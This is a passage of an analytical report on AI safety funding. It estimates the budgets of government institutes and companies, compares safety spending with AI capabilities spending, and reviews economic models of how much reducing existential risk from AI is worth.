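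CAISI's requested budget for 2027 is $27 million in NIST's submission but $28 million in the slides for *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The extra million is probably an inflation adjustment. NIST's total AI budget would rise by $17.0 million, of which $16.05 million is for expanding CAISI and the rest is for higher costs, and the slides seem to have assigned the full $17.0 million to CAISI.

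The expansion is the only increase in a request that would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, mostly by ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added. Congress doesn't have to approve the request. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to make CAISI permanent and authorise its funding. The centre can't spend authorised money until Congress appropriates it separately.

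### What the money pays for

Not everyone at these institutes works on safety. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI use through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, helping people deploy American AI securely, and protecting it from adversaries. Only the last two are clearly about preventing harm, although the centre also tests models for help with cyber attacks and with chemical or biological weapons. Counting its whole $10 million as safety spending therefore probably overstates how much it spends on safety.

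NIST's plans for the extra $16 million show in unusual detail what a government institute costs. About $11 million would go on rapid testing of new AI systems and $5 million on research and published evaluations. The centre would add 34 posts, which NIST counts as 25 full-time equivalents because it expects them to be empty for about a quarter of the first year. Their salaries would cost $3.7 million, less than a quarter of the increase. Much of the rest would go on benefits, research contracts, outside services and equipment.

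The top salary on NIST's list is $169,279, for senior research scientists, while OpenAI advertised its head of preparedness job at $555,000. The OpenAI job is much more senior, but a gap that large suggests government institutes will struggle to compete for experienced staff. The same money may still pay for more people in government than at a company.

Funding alone also doesn't keep an institute working. NIST said the larger budget would let CAISI publish eight testing reports in 2027 instead of four. By November 2026, according to ABC News, the centre had stopped publishing its research, had lost staff and had no permanent leader. The government had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its annual allocation was still $10 million, so a table of budgets would not show these changes.

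It is also hard to decide whether to count regulators. The EU's AI Office, which McAleese listed with 50 non-technical staff, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models. Estimates of government research funding should leave out most regulators, because enforcing rules is different from finding out how to make AI safe. An official who makes a company fix a dangerous model may still prevent more harm than a researcher who writes a paper about it.

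### How many people work at the UK institute?

McAleese's September 2025 roster gave the UK institute 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) said the institute had "grown to over a 100 technical staff", at least twice McAleese's technical count.

Hiring could explain some of this difference, but probably not most of it, because the institute would have had to double its technical staff in under a year while its planned budget was about to fall. The roster more likely missed people, since McAleese relied on public information and some people who test models for a government may prefer not to advertise it. DSIT didn't define "technical staff", which may include engineers who maintain testing software. The ministry also has an interest in showing that the institute is growing.

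The correction would add 50 people, or only 8 per cent, to McAleese's estimate of 604 technical FTEs in the field. But it shows that the roster could be wrong by a factor of two even for a large public body.

Staff probably aren't the institute's main cost. If it had 100 technical and 25 non-technical staff in 2025/26, its £66 million budget came to £528,000 per person, several times what a typical British civil servant earns. The money not spent on staff presumably went to computing, contractors and grants. With McAleese's count of 75 people, the budget would come to £880,000 per person, which is another reason to think that count was too low.

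### An annual total

The table below shows estimated yearly spending in 2026, in millions of dollars. The narrow column includes only the two national institutes. The broad column adds all of NIST's AI work and the smaller programmes, on the assumption that the National Science Foundation still gives what it did in 2024.

| Item | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 80 | 80 |
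| US CAISI | 10 | 11 |
| Other AI work at NIST | 0 | 45 |
| UK Laboratory for AI Security Research | 0 | 11 |
| UK Challenge Fund | 0 | 7 |
| US National Science Foundation | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **90** | **164** |

The broad total is probably too high for what it covers. The Challenge Fund's grants may come out of the institute's own £60 million, in which case the table counts them twice, and the laboratory's first round may have lasted longer than a year. But neither column includes the biosecurity and cyber programmes from October. A definition wide enough to include them would raise the total by about $130 million a year if Britain spent that £295 million evenly over three years.

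The figure for other governments is an assumption. If the EU, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and China each spent as much as the American centre, they would add $60 million to the narrow total, bringing it to about $150 million. If one of them spent as much as Britain and the other five matched the American centre, they would add $130 million to the broad total, bringing it to about $300 million. China adds the most uncertainty, because a broad definition could include a lot of state-funded research on reliable or controllable AI.

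On these figures, governments spend between a tenth and a little over a quarter of what philanthropists pay out. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than four times the UK institute's annual budget. But a government institute can do some things that a donor can't easily pay for. DSIT says the UK institute has access agreements with the major developers and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Such access often depends on trust and official standing as much as money.

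Government spending should rise in 2027. If Congress grants CAISI's request in full and Britain spreads its extra £120 million over three years, the two countries' institutes would together have about $160 million a year, up from $90 million.

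## How does spending on safety compare with spending on building AI?

In 2026, the leading AI companies probably spend between 20 and 40 dollars on research for every dollar spent on AI safety. Cloud companies spend about 260 dollars on data centres for every dollar spent on safety. The ratio can exceed 10,000 to 1 if only a few nonprofits are counted as safety and all AI investment is counted as capabilities. All of these ratios can be correct because they count different things, but people who quote one often don't say what they included on either side.

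### The two halves

The smallest widely used figure for safety spending is $133 million, the combined 2025 budgets of eleven American safety organisations. Counting all philanthropy gives about $1.3 billion for 2026, if donors' payments fall in the middle of the likely range. Governments add perhaps $0.2 billion. Safety work inside the four leading AI companies, the least certain item, adds roughly another $1.3 billion, for a total of about $2.8 billion.

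Anthropic's share prospectus covers only the first half of 2026, so its spending for the full year has to be estimated. For those six months, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $0.7 billion, which puts operating costs at $17.0 billion. For the third quarter, Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent, which implies costs of about $15 billion. If fourth-quarter costs are the same, Anthropic will spend about $47 billion in the year.

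Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of the year paid for research and development, and less than a third paid for serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Josh You estimated the third-quarter bill at nearly $10 billion. Another quarter at that level would bring the year's total to about $29 billion. If two thirds of that went to research and development, it would come to about $19 billion, which is a little low because it leaves out researchers' salaries.

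The figures for OpenAI's spending in 2025 are more reliable than those for 2026. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, published numbers from the company's audited accounts. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, of which $19.2 billion, or 56 per cent, went to research and development. The Financial Times reported the same total, as Stan (2026) noted in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

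Adding OpenAI's revenue to the cash it burns, meaning the amount by which its payments exceed its income, gives an estimate of about $75 billion for its total spending in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) is the source for the $45 billion burn. The revenue figure, about $30 billion, is a guess. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined sales at a yearly rate of $105 billion by late summer. Anthropic's third quarter accounts for about $67 billion of that, which leaves OpenAI with a rate of about $38 billion, compared with $13 billion of revenue in 2025. If research still takes 56 per cent of spending, OpenAI's research budget is $42 billion, a bit more than double the year before.

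Together, then, the two companies will spend about $60 billion on research and $120 billion on everything.

The figures for data centres are firmer because the big cloud companies tell investors how much capital expenditure they expect. This is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips. Fitzgerald (2026) collected the October forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX*: $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. Benaich gives roughly $733 billion.

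A figure for all AI investment is much harder to find. Vention's *State of AI 2026*, a marketing report from a software developer, projects $1.5 trillion worldwide, 59 per cent of it for hardware and infrastructure. This is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it presumably includes much of the cloud companies' $730 billion.

### Sixteen answers

The table divides each amount spent on building AI by each amount spent on safety. An entry of 46 means that 46 dollars were spent on building AI for every dollar spent on safety.

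| Safety spending | OpenAI and Anthropic, research ($60 billion) | OpenAI and Anthropic, all costs ($120 billion) | Four cloud companies, capital expenditure ($730 billion) | All AI investment ($1.5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven US nonprofits, 2025 ($0.133 billion) | 450 | 900 | 5,500 | 11,300 |
| All philanthropy ($1.3 billion) | 46 | 92 | 560 | 1,150 |
| Philanthropy and governments ($1.5 billion) | 40 | 80 | 490 | 1,000 |
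| Philanthropy, governments and companies ($2.8 billion) | 21 | 43 | 260 | 540 |

The largest ratio is more than 500 times the smallest. The top row overstates the gap because it compares 2025 budgets with 2026 spending. The cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2025 was $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Using that figure lowers the ratio in that column from 5,500 to about 3,100.

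The choice of column affects the ratio more than uncertainty about company safety spending does. If companies spent $2.6 billion on safety instead of $1.3 billion, the ratio in the bottom left would fall from 21 to about 15. Using capital expenditure instead of research budgets multiplies it by twelve.

### Comparing like with like

Capital expenditure is a poor match for safety spending, partly because of timing. A safety grant mostly pays a year or two of salaries, while a data centre built in 2026 will still be running in 2030. Accountants deal with this by spreading an asset's cost over its working life:

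cost in a year = purchase price ÷ years of use

Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If everything they bought from 2024 to 2026 lasts five years, the cost for 2026 is (250 + 410 + 730) ÷ 5 = $278 billion, plus an amount for older equipment. The total is well under half the $730 billion.

These companies' spending also supports search engines, advertising, shopping and office software, as well as computers rented to thousands of businesses that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Very little of that is comparable to safety research, such as trying to catch a deceptive model. Adding the columns together would also count some money twice, because OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025 and those payments help to cover the cost of Microsoft's data centres.

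According to their accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic both spend more on computing for research than on computing for customers. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft included $10.6 billion for research and $6.0 billion for the cost of revenue, which is largely the cost of running its products. Anthropic's split is similar. Because both companies report research separately, there is little reason to use data-centre spending instead.

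Research budgets are therefore the best figure to compare with safety spending. The safety figure should also be limited to technical work, because much philanthropic money pays for policy, campaigning and training. In McAleese's 2025 list of safety organisations, 55 per cent of staff were technical. If technical work receives the same share of philanthropic payments, or about $0.7 billion, technical safety spending totals about $2.2 billion, and the ratio of research budgets to safety spending rises from 21 to 27.

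The total for spending on building AI also leaves out Google DeepMind and xAI, although the safety total includes them. Google does not publish DeepMind's research budget. If the two together spend half as much on research as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, the total for building AI is $90 billion and the ratio is about 41. So a range of 20 to 40 covers the reasonable choices for the field as a whole, and the upper end is closer to a comparison of research with research.

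A comparison inside one company avoids some of these problems. In late 2026 Anthropic was spending about $40 billion a year on computing, perhaps $27 billion of it for research. Rough low, middle and high estimates of its annual safety spending are $0.4 billion, $1.3 billion and $4.3 billion, which would make spending on research computing roughly 65, 20 or 6 times as large. The low estimate of safety spending is more believable than the high one, so a ratio of 65 is more plausible than a ratio of 6.

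### Where the popular ratios come from

The best-known comparison comes from the investor Nathan Benaich's annual review of the AI industry. In the essay launching the 2025 edition, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), he wrote that eleven major American safety organisations would spend $133 million that year, "less than frontier labs burn in a day". The essay doesn't name the organisations or explain how he got their budgets.

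The 2025 total of $133 million is plausible for eleven groups, but it is too small to represent the whole field, since philanthropists committed about half a billion dollars to AI safety that year. The total is also already out of date. Coefficient Giving's latest grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI are together worth about $58 million a year, over two fifths of the 2025 total for all eleven groups.

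Whether the second part of the claim is true depends on what "labs" and "burn" mean. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, or $93 million a day, so the eleven budgets equalled about a day and a half of its spending. Its research alone cost $53 million a day, and the budgets would have covered two and a half days of that. No published figure suggests that any other AI developer spent more, so the claim is probably false for any single company.

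The claim is very likely true for the companies together. Spending $133 million a day comes to $48.5 billion a year. OpenAI spent about $34 billion of that, and Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI almost certainly spent the other $14.5 billion. A listing for Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report 2025* (2025) words the finding more carefully, as what the leading labs "collectively spend in a single day". The launch essay leaves out "collectively", so a reader could easily think the figure is for each lab.

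If the claim is read strictly, as one about losses, it was doubtful in 2025, since OpenAI's operating loss was $57 million a day and Google and Meta pay for their AI out of large profits. By late 2026 it was true of OpenAI alone, at least against the old safety budgets. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for the company's quarterly operating loss, or nearly $150 million a day. Anthropic's was $567 million, about $6 million a day. Comparing losses would put Anthropic's effort at about a twenty-fourth of OpenAI's, which is misleading because Anthropic's sales cover most of its costs.

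Net losses are an even worse measure of effort. Anthropic recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, nearly five times its operating costs. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from revaluing notes and other financing, not from spending on chips or researchers. OpenAI's published net loss for 2025, $38.5 billion, also exceeded its total spending.

Other popular ratios are wrong by plain arithmetic. One reference website puts the ratio of capabilities to safety spending at 10,000 to 1, and gives its inputs as $100 billion against $250 million to $400 million:

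$100 billion ÷ $400 million = 250

$100 billion ÷ $250 million = 400

The site's own figures put spending on building AI at 250 to 400 times spending on safety. With $100 billion spent on building AI, a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would mean $10 million spent on safety, about what the whole field was spending in 2017. The incorrect 10,000 to 1 figure may get repeated because it is easier to remember.

Another mistake is to compare multi-year contracts with a single year of safety spending. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about twenty times its current yearly computing bill. The payments must stretch over many years, so counting them all in one year would exaggerate the gap about twentyfold.

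### Counting people

Headcount ratios have the same weakness. In a 2023 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon afterwards joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, compared about 100,000 researchers working on machine-learning capabilities with about 300 working on alignment, a ratio of roughly 300 to 1.

Both figures are reasonable as rough counts. Leech had estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academics worked on AI, and McAleese had counted about 300 technical safety researchers in 2022. But most of the 100,000 were not building anything like ChatGPT. They included people who improve medical scans or predict the weather, so this comparison resembles the one with data centres. The count of safety researchers was also too narrow, for the reasons Leech gave.

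The ratio may not have changed much since. McAleese's 2025 roster lists 604 technical staff. If the 100,000 grew by 30 per cent a year for two and a half years, they would have numbered about 193,000 by then, or 320 for each safety researcher.

At the companies themselves the gap is far smaller. The table sets Olson's 373 safety staff and McAleese's stricter 85 against the same 11,000 employees, and assumes that a quarter of those employees do research:

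| Who counts as safety staff | Other employees per safety worker | Other researchers per safety worker |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a safety job (373) | 28 | 6 |
| Full-time technical safety teams only (85) | 128 | 31 |

The figure of 6 is too low, because many of Olson's 373 people probably don't do research. Olson's phrase "rounding error" describes the spending better than the number of people, because one employee in thirty is a small share but large enough that a company would notice if they all left.

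The two big machine-learning conferences held so far in 2026 published about 11 other papers for each one on safety, a ratio similar to the lower headcount ratios.

### Is the gap closing?

The evidence since 2024 suggests that philanthropic funding for AI safety is not falling further behind spending on building AI, although popular accounts tend to assume that safety is. Coefficient Giving has published its AI safety commitments for 2024 and 2025 under one definition, along with a forecast for 2026, so readers can track the ratio without changing what counts as safety spending.

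| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments | $0.168 billion | $0.351 billion | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's research budget | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion | $42 billion (estimate) |
| OpenAI research dollars per Coefficient dollar | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Four cloud companies' capital expenditure | $250 billion | $410 billion | $730 billion |
| Capital expenditure per Coefficient dollar | 1,490 | 1,170 | 730 |

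Capital expenditure nearly tripled in two years, as Chang (2026) also reported in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. Coefficient's commitments grew sixfold, so the ratio of capital expenditure to those commitments fell by half. The ratio of OpenAI's research spending to the commitments hardly changed, because that spending grew more than fivefold. The last column rests on a forecast and an estimate, and an error in either could easily account for the small drop from 55 to 42.

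This comparison covers only one donor and one company. Coefficient also pays out its grants later than it commits them, which raises all the ratios. Still, its grantmaking has kept up with OpenAI's research spending for two years, which suggests that money for safety has not been standing still. We don't know whether safety budgets inside the companies kept pace. With computing bills growing threefold or fourfold a year, even a steadily growing safety team would get a shrinking share of a company's spending.

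### Why a correct ratio can still mislead

Some safety work, such as training on human feedback, is part of product development, and companies record it as ordinary research. If a tenth of the $60 billion research budget, or $6 billion, has some real safety purpose, counting it as safety spending leaves $54 billion for other research against $8.8 billion for safety, and the ratio drops from 21 to about 6. Critics could fairly call this safetywashing, but counting none of the $6 billion is also a choice, and nobody knows what share of research serves both purposes.

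Infrastructure that both kinds of work share has a similar effect. A team that studies how a model deceives people needs a trained model. The ratio counts the training only as capabilities spending, although the safety research could not happen without it. Academics and nonprofits can often use such models for free, by downloading ones that companies have released.

Training runs also cost far more than most safety research. More than half of OpenAI's research budget in 2025 went to Microsoft, and Zitron takes this to be mostly the cost of training models. The money ratio therefore exaggerates the difference in human effort, which is probably why the gaps are smaller in company headcounts and conference papers. The money ratio is still useful because some safety research, such as testing whether a training method still works at full scale, also needs a lot of computing. OpenAI's Superalignment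 team reportedly struggled to get it. How much more computing safety research could use matters more here than the ratio itself.

Prices can also change the ratio without any change in the amount of work done on either side. Microsoft's finance chief attributed $25 billion of its record capital budget to higher memory chip prices, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about nine times the estimate for all safety spending worldwide. Between July and October, Microsoft also lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, which slightly reduced the ratio of data-centre spending to safety spending without adding any money for safety.

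## How much would it be worth spending?

Spending much more than the world does now would probably be worthwhile, but nobody can say how much more, because that depends on how much risk the money would remove. In the central case of the best-known estimate, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, the United States would spend 15.8 per cent of its national income on reducing the risk every year for a decade. That figure looks too high even on Jones's own assumptions. But his more modest claim, that the country could justify spending about $100 billion a year, holds even if the money reduces the risk only slightly.

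### A price for small risks

Governments put a price on small risks of death. They estimate it from what people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms, or from how much extra employers must pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of about $10 million or more.

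Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies that price to extinction. For a 1 per cent risk of death, the sum is:

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000 a person

This is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. If the danger lies in the next two decades, spreading the payments over that period would take roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year. Jones also points to Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He doesn't rely much on that comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody showed that 4 per cent was the right amount.

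The $100,000 assumes that spending removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, each person's chance of survival would rise by 0.1 percentage points, a gain worth $10,000. For 340 million Americans that comes to $3.4 trillion, or $340 billion a year for ten years. This is the most they should pay for that reduction in risk. The calculation leaves out what the reduction would cost, and Jones built a model to address that.

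### The model

In the model, one representative person divides an income *y* between consumption, *c*, and spending to reduce the risk from AI, *x*. The risk strikes once, at the end of a period of *T* years. The person chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now and δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as spending rises. V is the satisfaction from the rest of life if the person survives, and β discounts it because it comes later. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival. Rearranged, that condition gives the best share of income to spend, *s*:

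s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

- **η** is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent.
- **δ** is the risk itself.
- **v** is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Annual consumption is about $56,000 a person, so a $10 million life is worth about 180 years of it.

If η is 0.01 and δ is 1 per cent, values Jones regards as low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

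The full model replaces the guess for η with a curve:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Spending gradually removes the second part of the risk but can never remove the first, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. How fast the second part falls depends on α, which equals −T × ln(1 − ξ), where ξ is defined below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
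| δ₀ | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| v | Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| T | Years until the risk strikes | 10 | 5–20 |
| θ | How fast extra consumption loses its value | 2 | Fixed |
| β | Discount factor for each year | 0.99 | Fixed |
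| W | Value placed on future generations | 0 | Fixed |

In the baseline, spending an entire year's GDP would cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent, which few people would call an optimistic assumption about safety research. Even so, the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67 per cent.

Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

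| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk strikes in 20 years | 10.2% |
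| Future generations count a little | 29.5% |

If spending is more effective, the best amount to spend can be lower, as in the sixth row, because a smaller budget then removes most of the risk that can be removed.

The last row adds what Jones calls modest altruism. It counts as many future people as are alive today, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American, since they would have a whole life ahead of them. That triples the value of survival and nearly doubles the best amount to spend. Counting trillions of possible descendants would give a far larger number.

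Because most of the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing them at random from the ranges in the first table. The average answer was 8.1 per cent of GDP. About 65 per cent of runs gave at least 1 per cent of GDP, but 33 per cent gave zero. Assuming modest altruism raised the average to 18.4 per cent, and allowing the risk to be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent raised it to 20.7 per cent.

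### When the model recommends spending nothing

Zero is the best choice when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. Jones gives an approximate test for this:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

WTP (willingness to pay) is the value, in years of GDP, of removing all the risk that can be removed. In the baseline it is 0.6, because spending can remove half of a 1 per cent risk and survival is worth 180 years' income, which ten years of ageing and discounting reduce to about 120 by the time the risk strikes. The test then gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile.

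If spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, WTP would fall to 0.12 and the test would give 0.6, so the best amount to spend would be zero. Solving the full formula shows that spending is worthwhile only if it could remove more than about 12 per cent of the risk. Removing a tenth of the risk would be worth $10,000 a person, but spending nothing is still best because the model assumes that even a whole year's GDP would remove only half of that tenth.

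### Why 15.8 per cent looks too high

The baseline answer, spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years, conflicts with the simple argument that Jones starts from. That spending would cost about $134,000 a person and lower the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth $33,000 a person, about a quarter of the cost.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model expresses the value of life in years of consumption and spending as a share of a ten-year period, then compares the two as if the period lasted one year. Putting both in ten-year periods divides the value of life by ten. Because the formula multiplies that value by the risk, this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The answer for a 1 per cent risk becomes the one Jones gives for 0.1 per cent, which is to spend nothing. The answer for a 5 per cent risk becomes the one he gives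 for 0.5 per cent, which is to spend 8.3 per cent of GDP a year.

This makes the result depend much more on how dangerous AI is. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. The model still justifies enormous spending at those levels of risk, but at 1 per cent it does so only if money reduces the risk more easily than Jones assumed. The average of 8.1 per cent across the simulations would also drop sharply, because none of them has a risk above 2 per cent.

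In slides from August 2025, Jones claimed more modestly that it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. This can be checked without the model. Cutting the risk by one in 10,000 saves 34,000 American lives on average, worth $340 billion. Spending $100 billion a year for a decade costs $1 trillion, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, for instance from 1 per cent to 0.97 per cent. On Jones's baseline curve, the money would achieve only about a third of that reduction. But the curve leaves out any cheap early opportunities to reduce the risk, which a field as small as AI safety may well have.

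### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion without a model of this kind. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and ask whether preventing them passes the test that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution rules.

They take the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these give a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is constant, it is about 1.85 per cent a decade, and an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

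They then list measures such as better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety, and put the cost at under $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the whole package lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes like this:

1. A 0.1-point cut in the risk lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points, because a catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people.
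2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost, even though almost every input is pessimistic. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. With the department's main figures and a 0.5-point cut, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

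The weakest step is the 0.1-point estimate. Shulman and Thornley support it by claiming that, in a large set of possible worlds that fit what we know about our own, the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. That claim seems modest, but it is a judgement. The case is mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion of the total, or $1 billion a year, so the argument supports much smaller sums for AI than Jones's does. On the same cautious figures, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

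Shulman and Thornley avoid arguments about future generations because of what those arguments would require. If it would be an overwhelming loss for those generations never to exist, a government should accept almost any sacrifice today for a tiny cut in the risk, including very high taxes and deep cuts to pensions and medical care, and voters would reject such a government. Critics reply that people can think it especially terrible for their own generation to end humanity without wanting to sacrifice everything to prevent it. The disagreement matters less than it might seem, because Shulman and Thornley would also have governments fund things that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges, as far as citizens are willing to pay for them.

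### Objections

**The effectiveness of spending is a guess.** A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so a factor of over 1,000) asked what it assumed about the risk reduction per dollar, and added that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Jones's simulations partly address this by trying values from almost useless to almost completely effective, but his model doesn't allow spending to increase the risk. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, points out that everyone knew what fighting Covid-19 involved, but it is much less clear what an investment against AI risk would buy. Many of the proposed measures would also slow AI development, and Jones's model leaves out the benefits people would lose from that.

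Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty by treating the productivity of safety research as unknown. That is more honest, but it still leaves us without an estimate of that productivity. It is easier to work backwards from the spending to the reduction in risk that would justify it. At $10 million a life, the roughly $2.8 billion the world will spend on AI safety in 2026 is worth it to Americans alone if it lowers the risk by about one in a million.

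**The risk itself may be exaggerated.** Lashkari lists reasons to distrust surveys of AI researchers, including question wording and the tendency to overstate small probabilities, and quotes critics who think the best-known survey had a built-in bias towards disaster. Jones's baseline of 1 per cent is well below that survey's median, so it already allows for some exaggeration. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones assumes a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would harm people, without asking what incentives it would have. Growiec and Prettner, using a separate economic model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that even unlikely catastrophes justify very large spending, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop such systems at all.

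**The most effective health charities can save a life in a poor country for about $5,000**, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million that Jones uses. But the $10 million measures what Americans will pay to protect themselves, and if the United States applied the charities' figure to its own safety spending, it would stop building most crash barriers. A donor who simply wants to save as many lives as possible does have to compare AI safety work with the charities. In a world of 8 billion people, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, which a health charity could do for $40 million. The world's $2.8 billion of annual safety spending would match that if it cut the risk by about 70 in a million, or 0.007 percentage points. Many people in the field believe it does better, but nobody has measured its effect, whereas there is good evidence for the health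 charities. Those charities, however, would run out of ways to save lives for $5,000 each long before they had spent $100 billion a year.

**Societies don't pay this much to avoid extinction.** Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest much more, but doubts that it will. Her example is asteroids, which could also kill everyone. The United States has spent at most about $3 billion on finding and deflecting them, and she estimates that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is equivalent to saving about 4,100 lives at $0.75 million each, whereas Jones's method would use $7.5 million per life.

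Chevalier suggests that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or may simply be poor at judging small probabilities. In the second case, the low spending reflects a mistake rather than a preference. Her point about countries is harder to answer. A government that develops a vaccine can give its own citizens the first doses, but a country that makes AI safer protects everyone. Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people who would benefit, so other countries have a reason to wait for the United States to pay. Shulman and Thornley see the same fact as an opportunity, because a project too expensive for one country could be worthwhile for several that share the cost.

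**The amount worth spending may be more than anyone can use.** Neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley show that a field of a few thousand people could spend $100 billion a year well. Some of the money could buy computing power or pay companies to move more slowly, which takes fewer researchers, but the calculations don't specify how it would be spent.

### A fixed share for safety

Other proposals name a share without a cost-benefit analysis. In their 2024 *Science* paper, Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety. VentureBeat reported that the October 2023 draft also included ethical use in that third, and described the amount as comparable to funding for capabilities. The figure has no derivation, and seems to have been chosen to be large enough to change priorities while leaving most of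 the budget alone. If OpenAI and Anthropic followed the proposal, they would spend about $20 billion of their estimated $60 billion research budgets for 2026 on safety.

The world's $2.8 billion of spending on AI safety is about a thirty-fifth of Jones's $100 billion figure, less than a thousandth of his figure of 15.8 per cent of American GDP, and a seventh of what a one-third rule would require those two companies to spend. It is nearly three times the yearly sum for AI in Shulman and Thornley's package.

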